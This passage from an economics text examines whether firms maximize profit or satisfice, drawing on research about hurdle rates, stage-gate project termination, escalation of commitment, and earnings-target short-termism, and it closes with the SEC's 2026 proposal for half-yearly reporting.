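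Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a manager may decide by habit or by chance, but the firm will prosper only if its behavior is consistent with maximizing profit. Otherwise it will lose resources and eventually disappear.

Alchian's argument supports only the conclusion that a firm needs to make a profit and keep up with its actual rivals, which may all have the same bad habit. His travelers needed a road with gasoline, even if it wasn't the fastest. If every chain charges uniform prices, none loses customers to a chain with better local prices. A football team that kicks too often plays against others that do the same, and the league doesn't close teams for losing. In India, tariffs protected the textile firms from foreign competition, and the better-managed firms grew slowly because they relied on family members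 to run new plants.

A well-functioning market also doesn't show that the firms in it maximize profit. Artinger and colleagues describe a simulation by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which traders made random offers, limited only by their budgets, and the market still allocated goods efficiently. Similarly, Varian's model described the overall pattern of prices in the used-car market well, although the dealers didn't choose prices at random as the model assumes.

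Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) examined what the selection argument requires. Firms must keep their decision rules long enough for good rules to spread, and profitable firms must use their profits to expand. Some firms must already have a rule that maximizes profit, since competition can't select a rule that nobody uses. Conditions must also stay fairly stable. A refrigerator company's rule for buying steel, for example, may be right when prices are steady but wrong when they swing.

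In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), Winter showed that satisficing firms can produce the outcome economists expect from maximizers. His firms keep their methods while profits are satisfactory and search for new ones when they aren't. As efficient firms expand, prices fall and less efficient firms are no longer satisfied, so they search too. A few firms must keep experimenting even when profits are good, or the whole industry could settle on a poor method. According to Artinger and colleagues, Winter drew on Simon's point that goals and surroundings are enough to predict an organism's behavior if it is perfectly adapted, but that in a complex and fast-changing environment you also need to know how it adapts.

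In Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's model in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), a firm that maximizes profit eventually fails. Its owners prefer money now to money later, so a manager who maximizes the value of their payments keeps only a limited cash reserve and pays out the rest. Sooner or later, a long enough run of losses will exhaust any fixed reserve. If the chance of such a run is 5 percent in each decade, about 60 percent of these firms will last a century, but only about 8 percent will last five centuries.

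In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that keeps more of its profits can build up reserves fast enough to have a chance of surviving forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may therefore be non-maximizers, unless enough new maximizers keep entering. The spare cash that protects them is a form of organizational slack. But these survivors differ from maximizers in how much they pay out, not in when they stop searching, so the result undermines the claim that only maximizers survive but doesn't show that satisficers do.

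## Hurdle rates and the decision to end a project

Most large companies set a hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from new investments, and many tell their shareholders what it is. Business schools teach that the hurdle rate should equal the cost of capital, the return the company's lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Any project that earns more than the cost of capital makes the owners better off.

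The refrigerator company can buy a machine for $100,000 that will bring in $112,000 a year later. If its cost of capital is 8 percent, that income is worth $112,000/1.08, or about $103,700, today, so buying the machine would add about $3,700 to the company's value. But the machine's return is 12 percent, so managers with a 15 percent hurdle rate would turn it down.

Firms could forgo much more value on projects that take longer to pay off. An investment that turns $100,000 into $300,000 after ten years would add about $39,000 in present value, but it earns only 11.6 percent a year and fails the same hurdle-rate test.

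### High hurdles that rarely move

Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, matched survey answers from 127 chief financial officers to public data on their companies. The average hurdle rate was about 15 percent, roughly twice the average cost of capital. Yet Mante (2017), in a digest with the same title, reported that about three-quarters of the respondents said their hurdle rate represented their cost of capital. Some may have overestimated that cost. The gap is often smaller when companies supply both figures. CFO (2017), a magazine for finance executives, reported a median hurdle rate of 12 percent and a median cost of capital of 9.8 percent in a survey of 306 executives.

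Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. The average hurdle, based on 1,284 firms, was 15.7 percent, while firms estimated their cost of capital at 8.4 percent on average. More than half of this gap may come from how firms account for head-office costs. Many leave these costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle to compensate. Where Gormsen and Huber were certain that forecasts included all such costs, the average hurdle was 11.5 percent. If the refrigerator company's forecast of $112,000 omits $4,000 of head-office costs, the machine earns only 8 percent, and the owners lose nothing when managers reject it.

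Bookkeeping doesn't explain why hurdles change so slowly. Gormsen and Huber compared statements that the same firm made at different times:

| Time between statements | Share of hurdles that had changed | Change in the hurdle per 1-point change in the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 17% | about 0 |
| 3–4 years | 33% | 0.25 points |
| 12 years or more | about 75% | about 0.6 points |

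Managers generally knew that their cost of capital had changed, since about 70 percent of firms gave a new estimate within two years. In 2015, the finance chief of Ball Corporation, a packaging company, told investors that its hurdle rate had been 9 percent "for a long time", although its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent. Firms also seem to use their hurdle rates when deciding how much to invest. When the gap between a firm's hurdle rate and its cost of capital widened by one percentage point, its investment rate was 0.8 points lower the following year.

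Sharpe and Suarez (2014), in *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates*, analyzed a survey that asked chief financial officers how far borrowing costs would have to fall before they invested more. Of the 541 who answered, 68 percent said that no fall was likely to change their plans. Sharpe and Suarez also compared surveys of hurdle rates and found that the most common answer was 15 percent in both 1985 and 2012, although interest rates had dropped by about 8 percentage points between those years.

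Another survey question came closer to a direct test of maximizing. Executives imagined that they had just approved a project that barely met its hurdle rate. Sharpe and Suarez (2019) report in an appendix to *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates* that only 3 percent said they would delay or stop the project if interest rates rose by one percentage point, and 17 percent if they rose by two. Companies raise much of their money from shareholders, so a one-point rise in interest rates may increase the cost of capital by only a fraction of a point. But if the hurdle rate was the true break-even point, even that small increase should have stopped the project.

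### Why managers set hurdles so high

Satisficing managers might have picked a round number long ago, found the results acceptable and never revised it. The persistence of the 15 percent hurdle is consistent with this, as is the evidence in *The WACC Fallacy* that firms commonly use a single rate for all their projects, regardless of risk. Competition also seems to matter, because a firm with weak rivals can get by with an outdated rule. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with little market power lowered their hurdles after 2002 as capital became cheaper, while firms with more market power kept theirs fairly stable.

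However, more than half of the firms in one of the surveys that Sharpe and Suarez used didn't pursue every project that met the hurdle. They used the hurdle to screen proposals and then used some other method to choose among those that passed, rather than simply accepting whatever was good enough.

Jagannathan and colleagues think the missing cost is managers' time. The engineers who would install the refrigerator company's $100,000 machine can't run another project that year. If they stayed free, they might soon find one that returns $125,000 on the same outlay and adds about $15,700. Buying the first machine is a mistake if the chance of finding the better project is above 24 percent. If the engineers' time is worth about $6,500 on other work, a 15 percent hurdle is exactly right and serves as a reservation value.

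Scarce staff time can also explain why hurdle rates barely move. If a company has more good projects than people to run them, its cutoff depends on how many people it has, which cheaper capital doesn't change. In the survey, firms that said they were short of managers or staff set their hurdles further above their cost of capital than other firms did. Firms with plenty of cash also set especially high hurdles. *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (Love, 2017) quotes Jagannathan's explanation that many of these cash-rich firms are growing and expect better projects to come along.

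In *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, Wood (2026) argues instead that high, slow-moving hurdle rates are a successful way to manage lasting limits on access to finance. The evidence conflicts. When setting hurdle rates, financially constrained firms added a smaller margin to their cost of capital than other firms did in Jagannathan and colleagues' survey, but a larger one in Gormsen and Huber's data.

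A high hurdle can also account for the value of waiting. Suppose regulators will decide within a year whether to approve a new refrigerant, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The machine will bring in $130,000 if they approve it and $94,000 if they don't. The average is still $112,000, so buying now adds $3,700. If the company waits and buys only after approval, it has a half chance of gaining about $20,400, which is worth $9,400 today. Managers who reject the machine now because it misses a 15 percent hurdle would be right, even if they had never calculated the value of waiting.

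Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, found that indicators of the value of waiting explained 35 percent of the variation in hurdle rates between firms, whereas the standard model of financial risk explained 10 percent. Gormsen and Huber found that when a firm's risk increased, its hurdle rate rose more if its assets were hard to put to another use. We would expect this if hurdle rates reflect the value of waiting, but there is no obvious reason to expect it if they are round numbers that managers set and forgot. Still, in Sharpe and Suarez's survey, only 3 percent of the executives who explained why lower interest rates wouldn't make them invest more mentioned high uncertainty.

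Senior managers may also set a high hurdle because they expect the people proposing projects to exaggerate. With an 8 percent cost of capital, a 15 percent hurdle offsets forecasts that are 6.5 percent too high for income one year away and 87 percent too high for income ten years away. It is therefore a crude correction unless exaggeration grows very quickly with the length of the forecast. It may also backfire, because managers who face inflated hurdles typically respond with even more optimistic forecasts, according to O'Reilly's *WACC and Hurdle Rates*, an extract from a corporate finance book.

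If hurdles only offset exaggeration, projects at firms with high hurdles shouldn't be more profitable than projects elsewhere. Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which a firm mentioned both its hurdle and a project's actual return, and each extra point on the hurdle was associated with an extra 1.26 points of actual return. Managers probably prefer to talk about their successes, but that should be true at firms with low hurdles too.

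Barry, Carlin and colleagues argue in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that hurdles may even help in negotiations. A manager who has to earn 15 percent can't pay more than $97,400 for the machine. The company gains $6,300 instead of $3,700 if the seller accepts that price, and nothing if the seller refuses. The high hurdle therefore raises the company's expected gain if sellers accept more than 59 percent of the time.

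These explanations make it hard to treat a high hurdle as evidence of satisficing. The slow adjustment is better evidence, especially among firms with little competition, but researchers could test for satisficing more directly. A firm that sets a high hurdle because its managers are short of time should lower it when they have time to spare, and one that does so to keep the option to wait should lower it once the uncertainty has passed. A satisficing firm would keep its hurdle unchanged in both cases until its profits fell short of its target.

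Managers' explanations for their hurdle rates are inconclusive. On 123 calls, managers explained why their hurdle rate exceeded their cost of capital or why they hadn't lowered it. Gormsen and Huber report that 59 percent of firms said high or stable hurdle rates create value, and 33 percent mentioned risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Why Are Investment Hurdle Rates So Sticky?* suggests that some managers want to avoid regret or expect low interest rates to be temporary.

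### Stage gates and sunk costs

A company can end a project after approving it. Many companies divide development into stages and hold a review, called a gate, after each one. At the gate, managers compare the results with criteria they chose earlier, then either pay for the next stage or end the project. The management scholar Robert Cooper popularized this stage-gate system in the 1980s.

Suppose the refrigerator company wants to develop magnetic cooling. A prototype would cost $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, the company could spend another $4 million on a production line and earn $10 million. Committing the whole $5 million at the start would lose $2 million on average, because 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −2. With a gate after the prototype, the company spends the $4 million only if the prototype works. It then gains $0.8 million on average, because 0.3 × (10 − 4) −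 1 = 0.8. The project is therefore worth starting only if managers will actually stop it when the prototype fails.

At each gate, managers should ignore sunk costs, the money they have already spent and can't recover. A company that has spent $8 million on a project and can finish it for another $3 million should do so if it expects to earn $5 million from the result. Finishing would lose $6 million overall, but stopping would lose $8 million. If expected earnings fall to $2 million, the company should stop.

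Investors who know they should ignore sunk costs still find it hard to do. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a venture capitalist writes that he learned about sunk costs in business school but had to relearn the lesson through experience. Most of the follow-on investments his firm made to protect earlier ones were marginal or bad. He adds that reputation matters in a small industry, so supporting a struggling company may bring benefits that don't appear in that company's accounts.

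### Escalation of commitment

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experimental test of this problem. He had 240 business students play a company's financial vice president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. The students then saw how the chosen division had performed over the following years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

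Students who had chosen the division themselves gave it about $13.1 million when it had done badly, compared with $9.4 million from students who had inherited the choice. When it had done well, the figures were about $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Researchers call this tendency to put more money into one's own failing choice escalation of commitment, and Staw thought that the students were trying to justify their earlier decision. Students may also have sensibly given more because they had more faith in a division they had picked, but that should have raised the amount after success as well, where the difference was much smaller. No student had real money at stake.

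Venture capitalists invest in young companies in rounds that work much like stage gates. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied why they avoid ending unsuccessful investments despite having the experience and incentives to maximize profit. According to a colleague's summary in the newsletter Thought Sparks, expected returns fell as the rounds went on, but investors became less likely to end an investment because of poor performance. If they had stopped whenever prospects fell below a fixed threshold, they should have become more likely to end investments as returns fell. Guler's explanations include internal politics, the wish to look good to colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat and too much attention to sunk costs.

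The reluctance to end projects seems to hurt performance. Guler, in *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found that venture capital firms differed in how well they ended failing investments, but not in how well they managed successful ones, and that this difference helped predict their long-run performance. Firms with more experience and less organizational slack were better at stopping. Social ties may also make stopping harder. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, which covers 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies, found that domestic investors had a strong tendency to escalate their commitment.

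Spare cash has a similar effect in drug development. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), by Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established firms to advance a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. Their drugs then had worse results and were less likely to advance beyond the second phase. The pattern was stronger among small firms with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to managers who didn't want to give up their only promising drug, since doing so might have meant closing the company. Those managers may have been maximizing their own prospects at the shareholders' expense, like the football coaches who kicked too often.

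Clearer criteria may help firms decide when to end a project. After reviewing its failures, the drug company AstraZeneca stopped emphasizing the number of drugs in its pipeline and began judging each project on five scientific and commercial questions. The share of its drug candidates that made it through the final phase of trials rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. The company also narrowed its research to fewer diseases, so the new criteria may not account for the whole increase.

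### When it makes sense to continue

Managers who keep funding a project after a failure aren't necessarily escalating their commitment. Suppose the refrigerator company's engineers give a new compressor a 40 percent chance of working in customers' homes. A good design passes a laboratory test 80 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent. Finishing the compressor would cost $10 million, and a good design would earn $100 million.

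If the compressor fails one test, the chance that the design is good falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 16 percent

After the first failure, expected earnings are $16 million, so the company should continue. After a second failure, the chance of success is about 5 percent and expected earnings are about $5 million, so it should stop. An outsider who saw only the first failure and the decision to continue might wrongly conclude that the managers couldn't admit defeat.

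Failure is often harder to recognize in practice than in a laboratory test. In Guler's *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), investors' experience in the industry and distance from the company helped explain how they treated unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler infers that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress. Some of the investors who kept investing too long may therefore have misread the evidence rather than ignored it.

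A manager who is learning should respond to bad news from any source. Joshua Krieger found in *Trials and Terminations* (2021) that drug companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project after a competitor gave up on a drug for the same disease that used the same technology. The companies hadn't lost any money on the competitor's drug and had no decision of their own to defend, so this looks like learning. It also shows that companies can stop when the evidence is strong enough.

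Learning also shouldn't depend on who made the original decision. Staw, Barsade and Koput (*Escalation at the Credit Window*, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they recognized more of their bad loans after senior managers left. New managers had no need to defend the old loans, but they also had a reason to write them off quickly, while they could still blame their predecessors.

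## Earnings targets and managerial short-termism

Short-termism means giving up larger later value for better results now. Managers sometimes do this by canceling a good project because a reporting date is near. US public companies report their earnings every quarter, and stock analysts publish forecasts beforehand. The middle forecast, known as the consensus, works as an aspiration level because investors and directors judge the quarter a success or failure by whether earnings reach it. In Cyert and March's theory, reaching the aspiration level only ends the search, but an executive who reaches an earnings target may also get a bonus, a higher share price or another year in the job.

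Suppose the refrigerator company has sold shares to the public. Late in the year, its earnings stand at $9.8 million, against a target of $10 million. Its managers can still cancel a research project that costs $300,000 this year and would bring in future income worth $500,000 today. Canceling it raises earnings to $10.1 million, so the company meets its target. But the owners give up $500,000 to save $300,000, a net loss of $200,000.

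Managers who maximize the company's value would keep the project and report 98. Suppose the chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares and gets a $50,000 bonus if earnings reach 100. Canceling the project costs her $2,000 as a shareholder and earns her $50,000. She would keep the project if earnings were 95, because canceling it would raise them only to 98, or if they were 102, because she would already get the bonus.

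Satisficing managers might make the same cut for a different reason. When earnings fall below the target, they start searching for savings, look at the research budget first, and stop once they have found savings of 3.

### Why managers cut when investors expect it

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows that pushing up earnings remains a problem even when investors know managers do it and discount what companies report. In his model, managers care partly about today's share price. They can raise current earnings by borrowing from future earnings on bad terms, as the refrigerator company does when it gives up 5 to gain 3. Investors can't see how much managers borrow, but they work out how much to expect and subtract it.

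Suppose investors value the refrigerator company at ten times its underlying earnings, minus any value they expect cuts to destroy. Underlying earnings are 98, so the company is really worth 980 with the project and 978 without it. Its market value depends on what investors expect:

| | Managers keep the project and report 98 | Managers cancel it and report 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no cuts | 980 | 1,010 |
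| Investors expect cuts | 948 | 978 |

If investors believe the reported earnings, canceling the project raises the market value by 30. Investors learn to expect this and subtract 3 from whatever the company reports. If the company keeps the project and reports 98, investors then read it as 95, and the market value drops to 948. Canceling the project still raises the value by 30, so managers cancel. They deceive nobody, and the owners end up with 978 instead of 980. Managers would do better if they could promise not to cut research, but investors couldn't check whether they had kept the promise.

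In Stein's model, managers are maximizers and have no earnings target. They would cut research as readily when earnings are 95 or 105 as when they are 98, because each extra dollar of earnings raises the share price by the same amount. If companies cut just enough to reach a target, the dollar that gets them there must be especially valuable for a reason outside the model.

### What finance executives say they would do

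Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 US companies and interviewed others. They asked what the company might do if it seemed likely to fall short of its earnings target near the end of a quarter:

| Possible response | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | 79.9% |
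| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if the rules allow either | 40.4% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

To meet earnings targets, executives were much more willing to change business decisions than accounting assumptions, although changing an assumption would usually cost the owners less than canceling a project. Graham and colleagues suggest that the Enron scandal had made accounting adjustments disreputable. The scandal may also have made executives less willing to admit to them.

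The two most important benchmarks were earnings in the same quarter of the previous year, which is a historical aspiration level, and the analysts' consensus. About 86 percent of the executives said that meeting benchmarks builds credibility with investors, and 77 percent said it helps managers' reputations. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Only 40 percent mentioned employee bonuses. Several explained that their bonuses depended on an internal goal well above the consensus, so reaching the consensus didn't guarantee a payout.

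In interviews, executives said that investors expect any well-run company to be able to find the last cent or two of earnings to meet its target. If it can't, investors suspect that it has already used up its reserves and is hiding something worse. This resembles Stein's trap, but here a narrow miss is especially damaging. Graham and colleagues concede that executives facing such reactions may be choosing optimally when they sacrifice value.

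Of the executives surveyed, 78 percent said they would give up some value for smoother earnings. The same team argued in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time did. But only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and it recorded what they said they would do rather than what they had done. The "small sacrifice in value" they would accept could also be very small.

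### Results just above the target

If managers push earnings over a target, unusually many companies should report results just above it and unusually few just below. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found this pattern around zero, with US companies reporting small profits much more often than small losses. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of the companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit.

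Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton replied in 2005 that the way researchers prepare the data could produce the gap. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided earnings by market value to compare companies of different sizes, but investors usually pay less for companies that lose money. Suppose a company with $20 shares earns 10 cents a share, and a company with $5 shares loses 10 cents a share. The profit is 0.5 percent of the share price and the loss is 2 percent, so dividing by price pushes the loss away from zero and leaves a gap even if managers did not manipulate earnings.

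This objection doesn't apply to *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), which compared US companies' annual profits with analysts' forecasts without dividing by share prices. Companies were about 1.8 times as likely to just meet the forecast as to just miss it. Managers can also beat a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it, but Terry used forecasts from the start of the year, so later revisions didn't affect the comparison.

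Bonus plans contain targets too. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, studied 5,810 awards at 974 large US companies between 1998 and 2012, focusing on chief executives' awards that depended on an accounting result such as earnings per share. There was a clear pattern of more results falling just above the targets than just below them, though it involved only a small minority of results. In random samples of 50 results, the narrow band just above the target held 0.45 more results on average than the band just below it, and 0.87 more when the target was for earnings per share.

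The tests in the 2016 draft gave conflicting evidence on whether results also bunch at profit and sales targets. Gopalan (2017), summarizing the published version of the same title, reports bunching at profit targets but not at sales targets. This makes sense because managers can cut costs in December more easily than they can find new customers.

Bunching also disappeared when the target was relative, such as a certain rank among competitors. Managers don't know what result they need until the competitors have reported, so they can't aim just above it. *Get the Money* (2026), a study of insider trading, also found no bunching around relative goals. These results are hard to explain by a general tendency for companies to perform slightly better than planned.

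Bunching alone doesn't show that anyone destroyed value, because people may work harder when a goal is close. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate effort from manipulation, so they looked at how companies reached their goals. Companies just above their earnings-per-share goals had larger accounting adjustments and smaller increases in research spending than those just below.

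Terry found similar differences around analysts' forecasts:

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling, general and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | no clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
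| Top executives' pay | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower |

Accounting rules may explain why research and equipment differ. A company must subtract research spending from profit at once but spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Canceling $300,000 of research therefore raises this year's profit by $300,000, while canceling a $300,000 machine that would have lasted ten years raises it by about $30,000. Managers who wanted only to save cash would have no reason to prefer the research cut.

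Terry warns that these comparisons don't measure the effect of meeting a forecast. Strong companies with large research budgets can more easily cut enough research spending to meet one, so companies that just met their forecasts were probably stronger to begin with than those that just missed.

### Executives who are about to sell shares

In Stein's model, managers sacrifice more of the future the more they care about today's share price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested this by measuring how much a chief executive stands to gain from a higher price in a particular quarter:

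short-term incentive = α × ω × P

Here α is the number of shares the executive owns, ω is the fraction she expects to sell that quarter, and P is the price. If she has 100,000 shares at $50 and expects to sell a fifth of them, the incentive is $1 million, so a 1 percent rise in the price is worth $10,000 to her. The shares she plans to keep may discourage short-termism, because she will bear some of the later loss.

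Edmans and colleagues used the shares and options due to vest in each quarter, rather than the shares that executives actually sold. When shares or options vest, the executive becomes free to sell the shares or exercise the options. Actual sales are a problem because an executive who has seen bad news may sell shares and cut investment for the same reason, without either decision causing the other. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates several years earlier, when conditions were different.

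In quarters when the amount of equity vesting was one standard deviation higher, executives sold about $140,000 more equity. Annualized growth in investment was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or about 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic guidance and to beat the analysts' consensus by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat it by a wide one.

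Edmans and colleagues found the same result using only grants that were at least two years old. Few boards can predict a bad quarter that far ahead, so they probably didn't schedule the shares to vest when they expected good projects to run out. If executives normally invest too much and the cuts removed waste, other costs should probably have fallen too, but they didn't.

This is still indirect evidence that the owners lost money. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), a follow-up study, points out that an investment cut doesn't by itself show that the company lost long-term value. To measure that loss, a researcher would have to know what the canceled projects would have earned.

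Another approach is to compare public companies with private ones, whose owners don't follow a daily share price. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched US companies by size and industry. The private companies invested substantially more and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as we would expect if market pressure were the cause.

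But companies choose whether to go public, and matching can't remove every difference that affects this choice. The results also depend on the data. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2018) used US corporate tax returns and found that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Short-termism should hurt research most, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stock market makes companies invest too little in the long term.

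Private companies may also face short-term targets. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of executives at private companies said they would cut discretionary spending to reach an earnings target, and 59 percent said they would delay a project, both slightly higher than at public companies. About 70 percent of the private-company executives said that meeting benchmarks helps them avoid violating loan terms, compared with 27 percent at public companies. The sample of private companies was small, but the results suggest that a minimum set by a bank can affect managers in much the same way as an analyst's forecast.

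### The cost to owners and to the economy

Owners who lose money from short-termism could protect managers from the pressure. Terry suggests that they don't because the pressure corrects a different mistake. Managers may enjoy running a large research program, so they spend more on it than the owners would want. In a simple version of Terry's model, a manager keeps adding to research until

return on the last dollar = 1 − φ + θf

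where the return is in present value, φ is the manager's private benefit from a dollar of research, θ is the penalty for missing the forecast, and f is the amount by which an extra dollar of research raises the chance of missing it. The owners want the last dollar to return exactly 1. If φ is 0.09 and there is no penalty, the manager goes on spending until the last dollar returns only 91 cents. The board can restore the owners' preferred amount by choosing a penalty that makes θf equal to φ.

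In the full model, managers know better than analysts whether they are close to the forecast, so the penalty also leads them to cut good research when a small saving would let them meet it. Boards therefore correct only part of the overspending. Terry estimated that φ is about 0.09 and that short-term pressure makes a dollar of research seem to managers to cost about 2.4 cents more. Removing the pressure would lower the average company's value by about 1.25 percent.

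The economy still loses, because other companies learn from research they didn't pay for. Terry estimated that without short-term pressure, US growth would be 4.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year higher. Growth of 2 percent, for example, would rise to about 2.05 percent, and output would be about 0.25 percent higher after five years. Across a dozen variations of the model, the estimate ranged from 1.8 to 6 basis points.

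The gain to owners depends on the assumption in Terry's model that boards use short-term pressure only if managers overspend on research. Under this assumption, which can't be fully tested with the data, bunching of earnings at forecasts is evidence of overspending. If the pressure comes from impatient investors, the same bunching could mean that owners are losing money.

The size of the bunching is also a poor measure of the damage. Managers who can't predict their final earnings accurately cut research more widely to be safe, and many still miss or beat the forecast by a large margin. In Terry's model, this reduces bunching but increases the loss of growth.

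Critics of the stock market describe a much larger problem. *Stock market short-termism* summarizes their charge that executives slash research, dismiss productive workers and refuse to build factories to please Wall Street. The economist Steven Kaplan and the legal scholar Mark Roe doubt that the damage is so widespread. Kaplan points out that people have made this complaint for decades, so profits should have suffered by now, yet US corporate profits have remained high. Roe argues that severe short-termism should have left clear traces across the economy, such as falling research spending.

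*Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?* notes that research spending has reached record levels and share prices have been historically high relative to earnings. Investors have also paid high prices for companies with no profits, such as Amazon and Tesla in their early years. They could have made money only if profits arrived much later or other investors kept believing they would.

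This is good evidence against the claim that investors care only about the next quarter, but weaker evidence against Stein's model, in which investors value the distant future and use current earnings to predict it. Investors learn little from a loss that a young company told them to expect, but they learn much more when a refrigerator maker misses its forecast after meeting it for ten years in a row. Total research spending can also rise while some companies cut good projects each quarter, and nobody would notice a loss of 0.05 percentage points of annual growth in national statistics. The skeptics and Terry can therefore both be right if short-termism is common near earnings targets but its total cost is modest.

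### Quarterly or half-yearly reports

Less frequent reporting would give managers fewer targets to meet. Suppose the refrigerator company faces a target of 100 in each of two quarters and would earn 98 in the first and 103 in the second. With quarterly reports, its managers have a reason to cancel research in the first quarter. With one half-yearly report, they would report 201 against a target of 200 and could keep the research. But if they were heading for 98 in both quarters, they would be 4 short at the half-year and might look for a larger cut.

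On May 5, 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report in place of their quarterly ones. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company of any size could choose this by ticking a box on its annual report. The Long-Term Stock Exchange asked for a change in September 2025, and President Trump supported the idea a few days later, according to *SEC plans rule allowing companies to choose semiannual reporting*. Companies would still have to disclose important events as they happened.

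The SEC took comments until July 6 on making quarterly reports optional, according to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*. Zach (2026) writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever met so much opposition. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 comments, 99 percent of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Campaigners urged people to write in, so the comments aren't a representative sample, but most investors in a survey also preferred quarterly reports, according to Cohn (2026) in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*.

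Opponents worry mainly about information. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that professional bodies for investment advisers and analysts told the SEC that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for clients. The United States required only half-yearly reports before 1970. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardized. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

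The United Kingdom required companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. After the requirement ended, fewer than 10 percent of UK companies stopped publishing quarterly updates, according to *SEC plans rule allowing companies to choose semiannual reporting*. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found that neither introducing nor ending the requirement had a significant effect on companies' investment.

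We can learn little from the 2014 change about the effects of reporting less often, because so few companies did. The 2007 change is a better test, but UK companies could meet the requirement with a short description of how business was going, whereas US companies must publish quarterly accounts. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied US companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, and found that investment fell substantially when reports became more frequent. Modern companies also face analysts' forecasts all year, and these would probably continue under the new rule. Letting companies report half-yearly may therefore do little to reduce short-termism, especially if most keep their quarterly updates, as UK companies did.

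### Satisficing or maximizing the wrong measure

Most of the evidence fits the view that managers who stop just above an earnings target are maximizers whose rewards depend on the wrong thing, even though they look like satisficers. Their behavior changes with the reward, whereas satisficers who missed a target would search for savings whether or not their own shares were about to vest. Satisficers would also have less reason to cut research rather than equipment, unless they had already worked out which cut would raise reported earnings more.

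Bunching also depends on how the bonus is structured. Bennett and colleagues found significant bunching where extra performance earned less above the target than below it, but not where it earned more. They also found it where companies paid in cash, but not where they paid in shares, which keep gaining value if performance keeps improving. A manager content with reaching the target would behave the same way under all of these plans, so the differences are some evidence against satisficing, though these comparisons involve fewer awards and the tests didn't always agree.

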